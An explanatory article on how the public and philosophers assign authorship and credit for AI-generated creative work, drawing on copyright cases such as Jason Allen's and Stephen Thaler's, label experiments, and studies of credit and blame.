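# AI as tool or AI as author: how the public receives AI in creative work

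## Tool, assistant and author: the terms and how reactions are measured

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, pictures, music or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Image generators and chatbots reached a mass public in 2022, and their output soon passed for the work of illustrators and writers. People have disagreed ever since about what role these systems play in creative work. Some see them as tools, like cameras, and credit the person who uses them. Others think the system does the creative part of the job, which makes the user more like a customer who has ordered a picture. The answer affects who may hold a copyright or enter a competition, what artists should disclose to the public, and what buyers will pay. People may also judge the same picture or poem differently once they learn that it came from an AI system.

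### Maker, author, owner and credited creator

One person fills four roles for most books and paintings, and everyday speech does not separate them. The maker is whoever or whatever produced the work's words, lines or notes. The author is the party that a legal system or an audience regards as the originator of that expression. The owner holds the right to copy and sell the work. The credited creator is the party whose name the audience sees.

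In ghostwriting, the maker, credited creator, legal author and owner of a text can all be different. Moehringer (2023), in *The Ghostwriter*, recalls two years of work on *Spare*, the memoir that bears Prince Harry's name, so the maker and the credited creator were different people. In a hypothetical case with all four roles separate, a salaried writer at a book-production company writes the life of a retired footballer. The writer is the maker, but US law may deem the company the author under the work-made-for-hire rule, which the University of Iowa's *Terms & Formalities and Ownership of Copyrights* explains. If the company then sells the copyright to a publisher, the publisher becomes the owner, and the footballer, whose name goes on the cover, is the credited creator.

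The example depends on the ghostwriter being salaried. IBPA's *The Work-for-Hire Minefield* warns publishers that a flat fee and a missing credit do not by themselves turn a ghostwriter's text into work for hire. By default, the copyright starts with the human who wrote the text, so a freelance ghostwriter would usually be both maker and author.

An AI system can fill the role of maker without being a person, an employee or a rights holder. It is then much less clear who fills the other three roles.

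### Five levels of involvement

There are many ways of working between "a person made it" and "an AI made it." The scale below sorts them roughly by how much of the finished expression comes from the AI.

1. An AI system corrects a finished text. A researcher writes a paper and runs a grammar checker over it before sending it off.
2. An AI system suggests ideas that a person executes. A songwriter asks a chatbot for themes, picks one, and writes the words and music alone.
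3. A person rewrites an AI draft. A student has a chatbot write an essay, then reworks its tone and style before handing it in.
4. A person prompts, selects and edits. Jason Allen made the picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" this way in 2022.
5. A system produces and selects without direction, meaning that no person specifies the content or chooses among the results. The inventor Stephen Thaler told the US Copyright Office that a picture "was autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine".

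Thaler's application illustrates the four roles. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Confirms Artificial Intelligence Tools Cannot Register Copyright*, Thaler named the machine as author and himself as claimant, and presented the picture as a work for hire, which put the machine in the position of the salaried ghostwriter. Thaler himself said that nobody directed the machine.

A work is AI-generated when an AI system produced most of its expressive content, and AI-assisted when a person shaped that content with the system's help. Few people would call a spell-checked novel AI-generated. Similarly, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Copyright Office accepts that a person may use AI for song ideas or a preliminary outline and still hold copyright in what that person then creates. Institutions disagree about drafts rewritten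 with AI and images edited with it.

A newer scale sets its thresholds differently, which changes how some works are classified. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes six tiers, from 0 for no AI to 5 for full AI, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Spell-checking sits at tier 1 and brainstorming at tier 2, much as in the list above. But tier 5 covers anything a person generated entirely from prompts, "regardless of subsequent human editing", so Allen's picture would probably share the top tier with Thaler's. The five-level scale separates the two because people argue about the prompting, choosing and retouching that distinguish them. The REAL scale also puts a paragraph that a language model has lightly edited for grammar and clarity at tier 3, above brainstorming, while the five-level scale would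 count it as correction.

Any single scale of AI involvement also combines several different factors. A novelist who takes a plot from a chatbot and writes three hundred pages is at level two, even if the plot is the best thing in the book. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, review schemes that avoid this problem by using more than one dimension. One scheme distinguishes between the AI planning and the writer executing, and the reverse. Fang, Wen and Lee themselves use four questions: whether the writer could have done the AI's part alone, how much effort the writer spent, how deliberately the writer steered the system, and how much of its output went straight into the final text. A work can score high on both human effort and machine output, as Allen's did.

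### How Jason Allen made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"

Allen, a game designer in Pueblo, Colorado, wanted to make a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets singing opera on a stage. He typed a description into Midjourney, a program that turns text into images, and got back a grid of four pictures. He checked which parts of the description appeared in them, reworded it and tried again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief that draws on Allen's letters to the Office, puts the number of prompts at "at least 624". He chose a picture from the results, had Midjourney produce four variations on it, and accepted one.

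Allen finished the picture in other software. According to the Office, he enlarged it, fixed cosmetic details and flaws in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, reverses the order and describes the Photoshop stage as adding further elements, which would make his own contribution larger. Soon after his win at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, he said he had refined "at least 10%" of the image in Photoshop, as AI Business' *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair* reported. He had printed three finished pictures on canvas and entered them in the fair's digital arts competition, where "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" took first place and $300.

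Nearly all of this rests on Allen's word, and the figures vary. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair* reported about 80 hours of work and more than 900 renderings. The complaint gives 114 hours, calculated from 624 rounds, counting one minute per round for the program and an assumed average of ten for Allen's review. If every round produced four pictures, he had about 2,500 to review. He has never given the Office his prompts, so it could not check how closely the final image follows them.

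On any of these accounts, the picture belongs at level four. Allen came up with the idea, worded the prompts, chose the image and retouched it, while Midjourney drew the scene. He calls the result AI-assisted, but by the definition above it is AI-generated, because most of what a viewer sees came from the program. The Copyright Office refused to register the whole picture as his, and the resulting lawsuit was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

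The case is also dated. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that at each step in 2022, Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. Models from early 2025 onward let users change an existing picture by asking for the change in plain English, so a person who prompts, selects and edits today has finer control than he had.

### Attribution and provenance

Provenance is how a work was actually made. Attribution is what an audience hears or reads about the maker, whether or not it is true. According to IFLScience's *AI-Generated Artwork Wins State Fair Competition, Leaving Human Artists Unhappy*, Allen says he entered his picture at the fair as the work of "Jason Allen via Midjourney". The two judges say they did not know he had used AI. Both statements may be true, since in the summer of 2022 a judge could easily have not recognized the name "Midjourney" or have taken it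 for another drawing program. The attribution would then not have told the judges the picture's provenance, and they would have formed their own belief about who made it. Researchers call such a belief perceived authorship when it does not come from a label. Allen broke no rule, since the fair did not ask entrants to disclose AI use in 2022. It began asking in 2023, as Smithsonian magazine's *This State Fair Changed Its Rules After a Piece Made With AI* (2023) reported.

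Both judges added that they would have given the picture first place anyway. Even if they were sincere, this is weak evidence, because they had already chosen it publicly and their judging can't be repeated with the entry labeled "AI". Settling the question would require a second panel that knew about the AI but was otherwise like the first.

### How a label experiment works

In a label experiment, researchers show all participants the same work, but randomly tell some that a person made it and others that an AI system did. Everyone rates the work on the same scale, and the researchers compare the two groups' average ratings. The difference that the label causes is called the attribution effect.

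An experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, used this design. Kamper, Lin and Holyoak generated ten pictures with the image model DALL-E and introduced students to a fictional digital artist, Alex. Some students, picked at random, read that Alex had drawn the pictures with sketching software, while the others read that Alex had prompted an AI system to make them. DALL-E had made all the originals, so only the attribution differed between the groups. The students then compared each picture with later versions, which Alex had supposedly altered by hand, and rated on five-point scales how creative the new version was and how much it had changed.

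Assigning labels at random lets researchers conclude that the label caused a difference in ratings. If participants picked their own label, the difference could come from their traits, since people who dislike AI art may also be older, better trained in drawing, or harder to please in general. If researchers compared real AI pictures with real paintings, the difference could come from the pictures. Random assignment spreads participants' traits roughly evenly across both groups, including traits nobody thought to measure, and the balance tends to improve as more people take part. When the work is also identical, a difference too large to be luck can only come from the label.

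Both groups saw the same picture, so a lower rating under an AI label does not mean that AI pictures are worse. It also does not establish whether viewers are right to care who made the picture, or what about the label affected their ratings. Someone who reads "AI" may infer that the work took two minutes, or that the system copied other artists, and comparing two labels cannot separate these inferences. Kamper and colleagues addressed the inference about time in a second study by telling students that Alex had spent less than one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours on the original, whether drawing or prompting.

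Participants also have to believe the label. A student who thinks a DALL-E picture looks like AI may disbelieve the story about sketching software, and the measured effect will then be smaller than the real one. The participants were undergraduates at one university, and their ratings had no consequences for them. Those ratings don't measure willingness to pay, the most money or time a person would give up for a work. The best way to test whether a label changes willingness to pay is to give people choices with real consequences.

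### Effect size, moderators and mediators

Experiments use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). In an invented example, people who read that a person painted a picture give it 4.9 out of 7 on average, and people who read that an AI system made it give it 4.5. If the standard deviation is 1.4 in both groups, the effect size is (4.9 − 4.5) / 1.4, or 0.29.

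If we draw one rating at random from each group, the difference averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1.4 × √2, or about 1.98. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the rating from the group with the higher average will be the higher of the two about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect. An effect of this size could matter to a gallery selling thousands of prints, but it would be of little help in predicting how any one visitor will react. An experiment needs a little under 200 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test, so a small study that finds no effect does not show that there is none.

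Effect sizes from different study designs are not always comparable. When each person rates several versions of a work, researchers often divide the average difference by the spread of the within-person differences. Kamper and colleagues report an effect size of 3.39 for the contrast in rated change between unaltered and heavily altered pictures, while the simple formula gives about 4.9 when applied to the averages and standard deviations in the same paper.

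An average can also hide differences between people or situations. A moderator is a condition or trait, such as age, that makes an effect larger or smaller, or even reverses it. For example, Fang and colleagues gave 727 people written scenarios about AI-assisted writing and found that when a writer let the AI lead, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. A mediator is a measured belief through which a label may act on the judgement. One example is perceived authenticity, which is how far a work seems a sincere expression of someone's own experience or intention. An AI label may lower perceived authenticity, which then lowers liking. Claims about mediators need more caution than claims about labels, because researchers assign the labels at random but usually only measure the beliefs. A participant in a bad mood may rate a picture low on both authenticity and liking without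 either rating having caused the other.

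## Can an AI system be an author? The arguments

Label experiments cannot settle whether an AI system deserves credit as an author, because the answer depends on what an author is. Three arguments support the view that AI is only a tool, and two others give the system a larger role. Five cases help to test them:

- A photograph.
- A wall drawing by the American artist Sol LeWitt, who wrote lists of precise instructions for other people to carry out. People still draw new versions after LeWitt's death, as Hertzmann (2018), in *Can Computers Create Art?*, points out.
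- A commissioned portrait. The patron chooses the sitter, the clothes and the pose, and a painter paints the picture.
- A ghostwritten book, such as Prince Harry's *Spare*.
- A picture from a one-line prompt, for example "a lighthouse in a storm", where the user keeps the first result.

### Authors mean something by their work

One argument against AI authorship is that an author must intend to express something and an AI system has no intentions. If both premises are true, an AI system is not an author, however good its output. *Between Puppet and Actor* (2025) contains a strict version of the first premise, that an author must be able to make conscious choices about what a work expresses.

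Literary critics have doubted for a century that an author's intention matters. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026), in *The question of AI authorship*, trace this doubt from T. S. Eliot, who asked artists in 1919 to extinguish their personality, to Wimsatt and Beardsley, who argued in 1946 that an author's intention is no standard for judging a literary work. But these are views about how to read, and a critic who ignores what Eliot meant by a line still believes that Eliot wrote it. Duman and colleagues themselves separate the writer's role in crafting a text from its interpretation. The novelist Italo Calvino went further in a 1967 lecture, calling writers "writing machines" that a mechanical device could replace. If writing only rearranges existing words and conventions, a machine can do it. But a person can rearrange old words to tell somebody something, and Calvino's description leaves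 out that purpose.

Anscomb defends the second premise in *Creating Art with AI* by examining AICAN, an image generator that Ahmed Elgammal's group at Rutgers University built in 2017. AICAN has two neural networks. One learns from 80,000 Western artworks to judge whether an image is art and which style it belongs to. The other produces images, and scores best when the first network classifies an image as art but can't identify its style. AICAN therefore assesses its own output, but by a standard its developers chose. Anscomb concludes that it follows other people's reasons and has none of its own.

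That conclusion is harder to defend for the language models of 2026. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), highly capable models behave coherently enough that describing them as having beliefs predicts their behavior well, which was not reliably true of early models. The paper leaves open whether they really believe anything. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen see no clear argument against a model having a "lightweight" intention, such as the general intention to belong to a community of speakers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that speakers also need specific intentions, for instance to settle which of two things an ambiguous word refers to, and that models cannot have those. A third position, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves room for, is that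 a model's words may refer to things without the model having any mental states.

Nobody has shown that the second premise is false, but it is less secure than it was a few years ago. The new evidence concerns language models, though, and there is much less reason to attribute beliefs or aims to a program that only turns captions into images.

### Authors answer for their work

Publishers mostly argue instead that an author must be able to answer for a work, which means explaining it, correcting it and taking the blame for it. An AI system can do none of this, they say, so it can't be an author. Duman and colleagues report a consensus in publishing based on this argument. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, likewise bases authorship on agency, responsibility and expression, not on output alone.

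The problem with the first premise is that someone can make a work without being the one who answers for it. Prince Harry answers for *Spare*, though Moehringer wrote it. A four-year-old can't take responsibility for a drawing, yet the drawing is plainly the child's. A defender could weaken the premise to require only that an author be the kind of being that can come to answer for things, as the child will. That accounts for the drawing but not for *Spare*, where the credited creator is accountable rather than the person who wrote the book.

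One could also object that a chatbot will explain a line it wrote, correct it and apologize if asked. But a chatbot loses nothing by apologizing, because nobody can sue it, fine it or damage its career. If its text libels someone, the injured person will hold the user or the company responsible. The second premise is therefore easier to defend than the first.

Even so, the person responsible for a work may not be its author. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes an influential view that credit and blame are asymmetric. On this view, someone who publishes a defamatory AI text may deserve full blame for it, while someone who publishes a beautiful one deserves little credit.

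### Art is a social act

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe who has also exhibited art, argues that art is an interaction between social agents. These are beings with something like the status of persons, who deserve empathy and moral consideration. Computers are not social agents, so in Hertzmann's view they can't make art, just as people don't give presents to their coffeemakers.

Hertzmann supports the first premise by arguing that beauty isn't enough to make something art. Nobody calls the Grand Canyon or a honeycomb a work of art. Having an idea isn't enough either, which Hertzmann illustrates with an imaginary "Intent Machine", a program that picks a news item and an attitude towards it at random, pays crowdworkers to turn the idea into pictures and rank them, and writes its own artist's statement. Hertzmann expects gallery visitors to credit whoever built the program, but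 does not test this prediction in the essay.

People also make art with no audience in mind, such as poems they burn. Hertzmann answers that singing to oneself is still a fundamentally social activity, even if one does it alone. This is reasonable, but it weakens the argument. If a private poem counts because it belongs to a social practice, someone could argue that a poem by a machine that learned the practice from people counts too.

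The second premise is weaker now than when Hertzmann wrote in 2018. People then treated Siri and Alexa mostly as interfaces, and AI programs failed outside narrow tasks. Hertzmann allowed that an AI system could become an artist without human-level intelligence if people came to see it as a social agent, much as they have relationships with pets. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) cites research in which users experience an AI system as a teammate or partner. Hertzmann and Cao both reply that seeming like a partner does not make something one. Hertzmann adds that calling a shallow program an artist would mislead people about its feelings and take credit from its designers. But if seeming like a partner is not enough, the social argument depends on whether the system really has an inner life, and so on the same unsettled facts as the argument from intention.

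### The system fixes most of the detail

When someone types "a lighthouse in a storm", the system determines the shape of the tower, the color of the sky and where the waves break. If the author is whoever determines most of a work's expressive detail, the system is the author. Anscomb reports that Elgammal exhibited AICAN's pictures under AICAN's name alone because the machine picks the style, subject, composition, colors and texture. The researcher Max Kreminski calls the result of such prompting "the dearth of the author", which The Tech (2025) explains as the prompt underspecifying the work and leaving countless decisions to the system.

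One reply is that the decisions belong to the people who built and trained the system. In 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy* for $432,000 as a work "created by an algorithm", but someone had written the code, and a French art collective had trained the program on 15,000 old portraits. Still, these people only shaped the range of pictures the program could produce. None of them decided what this face would look like, so the premise that the system fixed the detail still holds.

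The other premise is weaker. Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, imagine one person pouring wine into a glass while another photographs the splashes. The wine determines every ripple and bubble in the pictures, but nobody thinks it deserves credit. Anscomb would answer that an image generator's results, unlike the wine's, aren't accidental, so it may earn some credit for production without being creative. Young and Terrone doubt this. They argue that sharing authorship with the user would require the same sort of agency that the user has, which a system that merely runs a procedure by itself lacks.

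Determining a work's details therefore makes something an author only if it is already the right kind of agent, so defenders of AI authorship first have to win the dispute about intention.

### The user cannot foresee the picture

The last argument, about control, is that someone who prompts an image generator isn't the author of the image, because an author can foresee at least the main features of a work and a prompter often can't. Cross argues in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* that a photographer who puts a filter on a lens could in principle know exactly how the photograph will change, while a prompter could not know exactly what the system will produce. Young and Terrone compare prompting with painting in watercolor. A painter can't control how the paper soaks up the paint but does decide where the houses go, whereas someone who prompts for a watercolor of a London street leaves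 both to the system.

But surprise seems a poor reason to disqualify an artist. Anscomb cites the philosopher Berys Gaut's point that someone making something new can't know in advance precisely both the goal and how to reach it. *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New?* (2025) goes further, treating unplanned properties as normal in every visual artifact. Some artists aim for surprise. Cross discusses Sofia Crespo's *Critically Extant* (2022), a series of AI pictures of endangered and extinct species that look very little like the animals. The mismatch shows how poorly the images available online represent these species, and Crespo could make that point without foreseeing any single picture.

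These artists differ from the one-line prompter in how they respond to a surprise. Cao offers the most detailed test of this. A person's reasons must be able to form and change during the work, and they must affect where it goes next. The person must also reflect on those reasons and adopt them, and must be able to reject the system's default direction. Cao regards meeting these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for authorship. The number of prompts doesn't show whether someone meets them, since a person can prompt hundreds of times and still only choose among the options the system offers. Jason Allen's 624 prompts are therefore evidence of persistence, but to judge his authorship, one would need to know why he changed them and whether the pictures changed accordingly.

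The premise about users is also less true than it was. In 2024, Young and Terrone wrote that a Midjourney user could ask for a tall sunflower but not for one that fills exactly a third of the canvas. Plain-English editing, which arrived in 2025, has loosened that limit. The argument still applies to someone who keeps the first lighthouse image without editing it.

### The five cases side by side

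Each column in the table takes the standard from one argument and gives the party that best meets it.

| Case | Means to express something | Answers for the work | Takes part as a person | Fixes most of the detail | Can foresee the main features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Photographer | Photographer | Photographer | Camera and scene | Photographer |
| LeWitt wall drawing | LeWitt | LeWitt | LeWitt and the people drawing | LeWitt, with some left to the people drawing | LeWitt |
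| Commissioned portrait | Painter, perhaps also the patron | Painter | Painter and patron | Painter | Painter |
| Ghostwritten book | Ghostwriter and named subject | Named subject | Ghostwriter and named subject | Ghostwriter | Ghostwriter |
| One-line prompt | User, in outline only | User, after publishing it | User | AI system | Nobody |

The AI system qualifies as an author under only one of the five standards, and that standard would also count a camera and a landscape as authors when someone takes a photograph. The user's claim is also weak, because the user meets the two standards that require only a person but meets the other three barely or not at all.

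Someone who writes a one-line prompt most resembles a patron, who supplies the subject and may refuse the result but isn't the author of the portrait. People who want to credit the prompter can point to Jeff Koons, who relies entirely on assistants for technical skill and calls himself the "idea person", as Cross notes. The art world still credits him. The two cases differ partly in how far the work follows one person's continuing decisions. If Koons sends a sculpture back until it meets his own standard, his reasons shape it in the way Cao requires. A patron who asks for a portrait of her father in uniform and pays on delivery leaves those decisions to the painter. Someone who accepts an image generator's first image is closer to the patron, but a week spent redirecting the generator would bring them closer to Koons.

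### Works without an author

The patron's portrait has an author because a painter made it. If an AI system takes the painter's place and is not an agent, nobody is left to be the author. The arguments about detail and foresight then show only that the user isn't the author. Concluding that the system is the author requires the further premise that every work has one.

Irmak (2024) argues in *Artifacts Without Authors* that generative AI produces artifacts that have no author. This conflicts with a common philosophical definition of artifacts as intentional products of human activity, which suggests that every artifact must have an author. An obvious objection is that the user intended to make a picture, but a user who wants a picture of a lighthouse has no intentions about the particular tower and waves that appear in it.

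An authorless poem raises a further problem, because many readers take a poem to mean what its author meant. *Texts Without Authors* surveys six theories of literary meaning that bear on this problem. The thesis *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence* defends one solution, in which the user is a curator who discovers the text rather than creating it. Readers then find its meaning by imagining a possible author and asking what that author would have meant. This explains how an AI poem could be worth interpreting, though it requires some pretense from readers.

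Other writers think it is a mistake to look for a single author. In *Authorship After Generative AI*, Uebel and Hamamra (2026) argue that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labor, and that the idea of the solitary author hides this. Creative work does depend on these things, but a novelist who draws on earlier books still decides what happens in each chapter, while nobody makes the corresponding decisions about the lighthouse.

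Young and Terrone account for the engaged user's role by comparing an image generator to a plot of land. A gardener sows, prunes and waits to see what grows, and has enough control to give the garden a personal character without shaping every leaf. In their view, the generator is a medium, like soil and plants, rather than an agent or strictly a tool. The comparison also allows for works without an author, since flowers can grow on waste ground that nobody tends.

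### What the history of photography supports

People who defend prompting as an art often answer that critics once dismissed photography in the same way. Those early critics made several different objections. Louis Daguerre and William Henry Fox Talbot introduced the first practical processes in 1839, mainly as ways to keep records. In an 1857 essay, the critic Elizabeth Eastlake set out to decide "how far the sun may be considered an artist" (quoted in On This Date in Photography's *June 1*, 2019). According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Lady Elizabeth Eastlake*, she credited the sun as the author of photographs, which is close to the argument that the AI system determines the detail. Eastlake wanted photography to record facts with the impartiality of "an unreasoning machine" (quoted in Nearby Cafe's *Lady Elizabeth Eastlake (1809-1893)*) and to leave art to artists.

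*Dream machine* (2026) recounts that in 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called the photographic industry the mortal enemy of art and a refuge for failed painters who were too lazy or too poorly equipped to finish their studies. Critics of AI art make both complaints today. Neither complaint bears on authorship, because a picture can have an author even if that person is lazy or the picture is harmful.

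Photographers won acceptance slowly, partly by making their choices visible. From about 1885 the Pictorialists posed their subjects as painters did, altered prints in the darkroom and favored a soft, hazy look. They also founded societies and journals and held juried exhibitions. Hertzmann treats Alfred Stieglitz's 1910 show at the Albright Gallery in Buffalo as the point where photography was firmly established as art, although the US Supreme Court had accepted a photographer as an author in 1884, in Burrow-Giles v. Sarony. *Dream machine* dates full acceptance to the end of 1940, when the Museum of Modern Art in New York founded the first photography department at a major museum. By then photographers no longer had to imitate painting, and one influential view held that their authorship lay in how they framed the image, as Noema's *What Is AI Doing To Art?* explains.

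The comparison between photography and image generators holds in two respects. First, early photographers often couldn't predict their results either. Eastlake, in *Photography*, describes going out on a perfect day with the chemicals in order and coming home with a set of blanks. The blanks were failures, however, while a generator that returns a different image each time is working as designed. Second, artists in both media benefit from making many images and choosing among them. *From Creation to Curriculum* (2024) compares photographers studying contact sheets, which show many small prints side by side, with AI artists who may generate thousands of images to get one worth exhibiting.

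The history is weaker as a forecast. Hertzmann infers from photography, film and computer animation that AI tools will also gain acceptance, but these are all technologies that succeeded. Paintings by chimpanzees and elephants never gained acceptance, as the same essay notes, and a campaign to give a monkey the copyright in its selfie failed. Photography's success also doesn't support the case for AI authorship, because the art world came to credit photographers rather than their cameras.

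The comparison with photography is weak because the detail in the two kinds of image comes from different sources. The artists Eldagsen, who entered an AI image in a photography contest, and Astray, who entered a photograph in an AI contest, reject the artist Joan Fontcuberta's proposal to call AI images "algorithmic photography" (Eldagsen and Astray, 2026). They have a point even for the most careless snapshot. A tourist who photographs a lighthouse may put in less effort than Allen did, but the tourist has seen that tower in that light and pointed the camera at it. Someone who writes a one-line prompt has chosen a description that countless different pictures would fit, and first sees the lighthouse when the system returns the image. The difference is smaller when a user supplies a sketch and keeps revising the result.

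## How people divide credit between the user, the system and its makers

### The sale of "Portrait of Edmond de Belamy"

On October 25, 2018, Christie's in New York auctioned "Portrait of Edmond de Belamy", a blurred and apparently unfinished picture of a man in black. Christie's expected it to sell for $7,000 to $10,000, but it sold for $432,500, according to History of Information's *Christie's Sells Portrait Painted by Machine Learning Algorithm for $432,500* (2018). The lot description, which Dazed quotes, names the Paris art collective Obvious as the publisher. A formula from the generative adversarial network (GAN) that produced the image appears on the canvas in place of a painter's signature. Like AICAN, a GAN pairs a network that makes pictures with one that evaluates them.

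*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) identifies the people who contributed to the portrait. Ian Goodfellow invented the GAN, and Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala developed the version that generated the portrait. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, wrote code that used this version to produce Renaissance-style pictures, and put it online along with networks he had trained. Obvious apparently reused Barrat's code with few changes, then selected, printed, marketed and sold the portrait. Neither Barrat nor the researchers received any of the money.

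It is less clear who trained the network. *Algorithm art fetches $432,500 at NY auction* (Triomphe, 2018) reports that Pierre Fautrel of Obvious ran 15,000 portraits through the software. Barrat said the group's early pictures were identical to the output of his own trained networks. His code had an open-source license, and Obvious had asked him for permission to use it. Barrat objected that he had asked for credit a few weeks later, when he first saw the images for sale, according to Fortune (2018).

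The sellers gave much of the credit to the machine. Obvious told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art", and Christie's wrote that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie's Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence* called this attribution the whole appeal of an otherwise mundane picture. If so, Obvious profited from a description that omitted most of the people who made the picture possible.

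### Calling the system a tool or an agent

Epstein and colleagues based two experiments on the case, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 127 people read about Alice, an artist who works with a program called ELIZA. The program combines photographs uploaded by strangers into a ghostly figure and adds it to a scene from the news. Timmy wrote the program, and Casey, a curator, picks one picture to auction. Some participants read that the picture sold for $400,000, others that a court imposed a $400,000 fine for violating copyright. They rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 7 and divided the sale money or fine among the humans. Participants who saw ELIZA as more humanlike than most did gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the rest.

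That is only a correlation, so the second experiment randomly assigned 320 people to read one of two descriptions. In the tool version, Alice uses ImageBrush, software that "executes simple commands". In the agent version, she collaborates with SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from her. People who read the agent version held the system and Timmy more responsible, and Alice less. If the two groups were about equal in size, the reported statistics imply effect sizes of about 0.38 for Alice, 0.35 for Timmy and 0.29 for the system. The effect on money was larger, about 0.60 for Alice and 0.49 for Timmy, with no sign of a difference between awards and fines.

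In both versions, the artist ranked first among the humans, followed by the curator, the technologist and the people who had uploaded photographs. In MIT Sloan's *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020), Epstein warns that humanizing AI may stop the public from holding individuals responsible. The results support a narrower concern, since some responsibility moved from one human to another.

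The two versions also differ in who does the work, not only in tone. In the tool version Alice plans the picture, finds the photographs and makes the ghost, while in the agent version SARA does all of this. A participant who gave Alice less credit in the agent version may have done so because she did less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the humanlike language from that of the behavior it describes. Cao cites the experiment as evidence that agent language dilutes an artist's authorship even when the artist makes the final selection, but in both versions Casey, not Alice, selects the picture.

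### Credit falls with AI use, but blame does not

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that credit and blame for AI-assisted work are asymmetric. They reasoned that people earn credit through effort, skill or creativity, and may contribute less of each when they use an AI system. But carelessness is enough for blame, and publishing a harmful text without checking it is careless whether a person or an AI wrote it.

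*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested how using AI changes the credit or blame a person receives for a text. The study surveyed 1,802 people in four countries between July and September 2023. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin either wrote the post unaided, used a standard chatbot, or used a personalized one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences in points, with effect sizes in brackets. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

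| Country | Participants | Credit: standard AI vs. no AI | Credit: personalized vs. standard AI | Blame: standard AI vs. no AI | Blame: personalized vs. standard AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | −18.5 (0.74) | +14.3 (0.58) | +11.4 (0.67) | +1.8 (0.11)* |
| United States | 463 | −24.7 (0.96) | +17.6 (0.68) | +5.5 (0.33)* | −2.7 (0.16)* |
| China | 603 | −11.8 (0.59) | +5.1 (0.26)* | −3.1 (0.20)* | +5.3 (0.34) |
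| Singapore | 288 | no data | +17.6 (0.68) | no data | +3.7 (0.18)* |

In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with unaided writing. The increase in blame for personalized AI among Chinese participants was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for experience with AI and attitudes to technology.

Participants gave Robin more blame than credit even when Robin used no AI, so the gap between the two ratings alone doesn't show an effect of AI. The changes in each rating are better evidence. When Robin used a standard chatbot, credit fell by 12 to 25 points, but blame didn't clearly fall in any country. Whether using a chatbot increases blame is uncertain. The increase in Britain was large, and the American sample had fewer than 80 people per version, so a real effect of the size measured there could easily have gone undetected.

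Personalization brought Robin's credit back to roughly the level for unaided writing. Some participants explained that the text drew on Robin's earlier work, which suggests that people give credit for work done before the prompt. However, the text was an informative blog post, and readers may care more about who chose the words of a poem.

Epstein's participants moved awards and fines in the same direction, while Earp's reduced credit but not blame. This may be because Epstein's participants could blame the programmer instead of the artist, whereas Earp's rated only Robin. The asymmetry between credit and blame may therefore be weaker when participants also consider the people who built the system.

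People who use AI in their work don't always judge themselves as observers do. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) reports a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt less ownership of code the more an AI system contributed, but remained about as willing to answer for it. This matches the asymmetry between credit and responsibility in observers' judgments. But in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students with open access to ChatGPT claimed credit for correct answers and blamed the AI for errors.

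### The system gains less credit than a human helper

Formosa and colleagues (2025) asked 602 people about an author who had a small, medium or large amount of help with a short novel from either a person or an AI system. The more help the author had, the less authorship and responsibility participants gave the author, and it made no difference which kind of helper it was. But participants gave a human helper more authorship and responsibility than an AI system that had done the same amount.

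People judge plagiarism in a similar way. *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) reports five experiments with 1,705 people about Emma, who enters someone else's poem in a contest as her own. In the first, participants rated how immoral this was from 1 to 7. Using a poem from ChatGPT scored 5.67 and using one that a friend had written for her scored 5.65, while using an old poem from a little-known blog scored 6.18. Participants condemned her more as the copied share rose from 20% to 80%. In later experiments, they judged her more harshly if the friend or blog had refused permission, but not if ChatGPT had. They denied Emma credit for ChatGPT's poem but did not treat ChatGPT as someone she had wronged.

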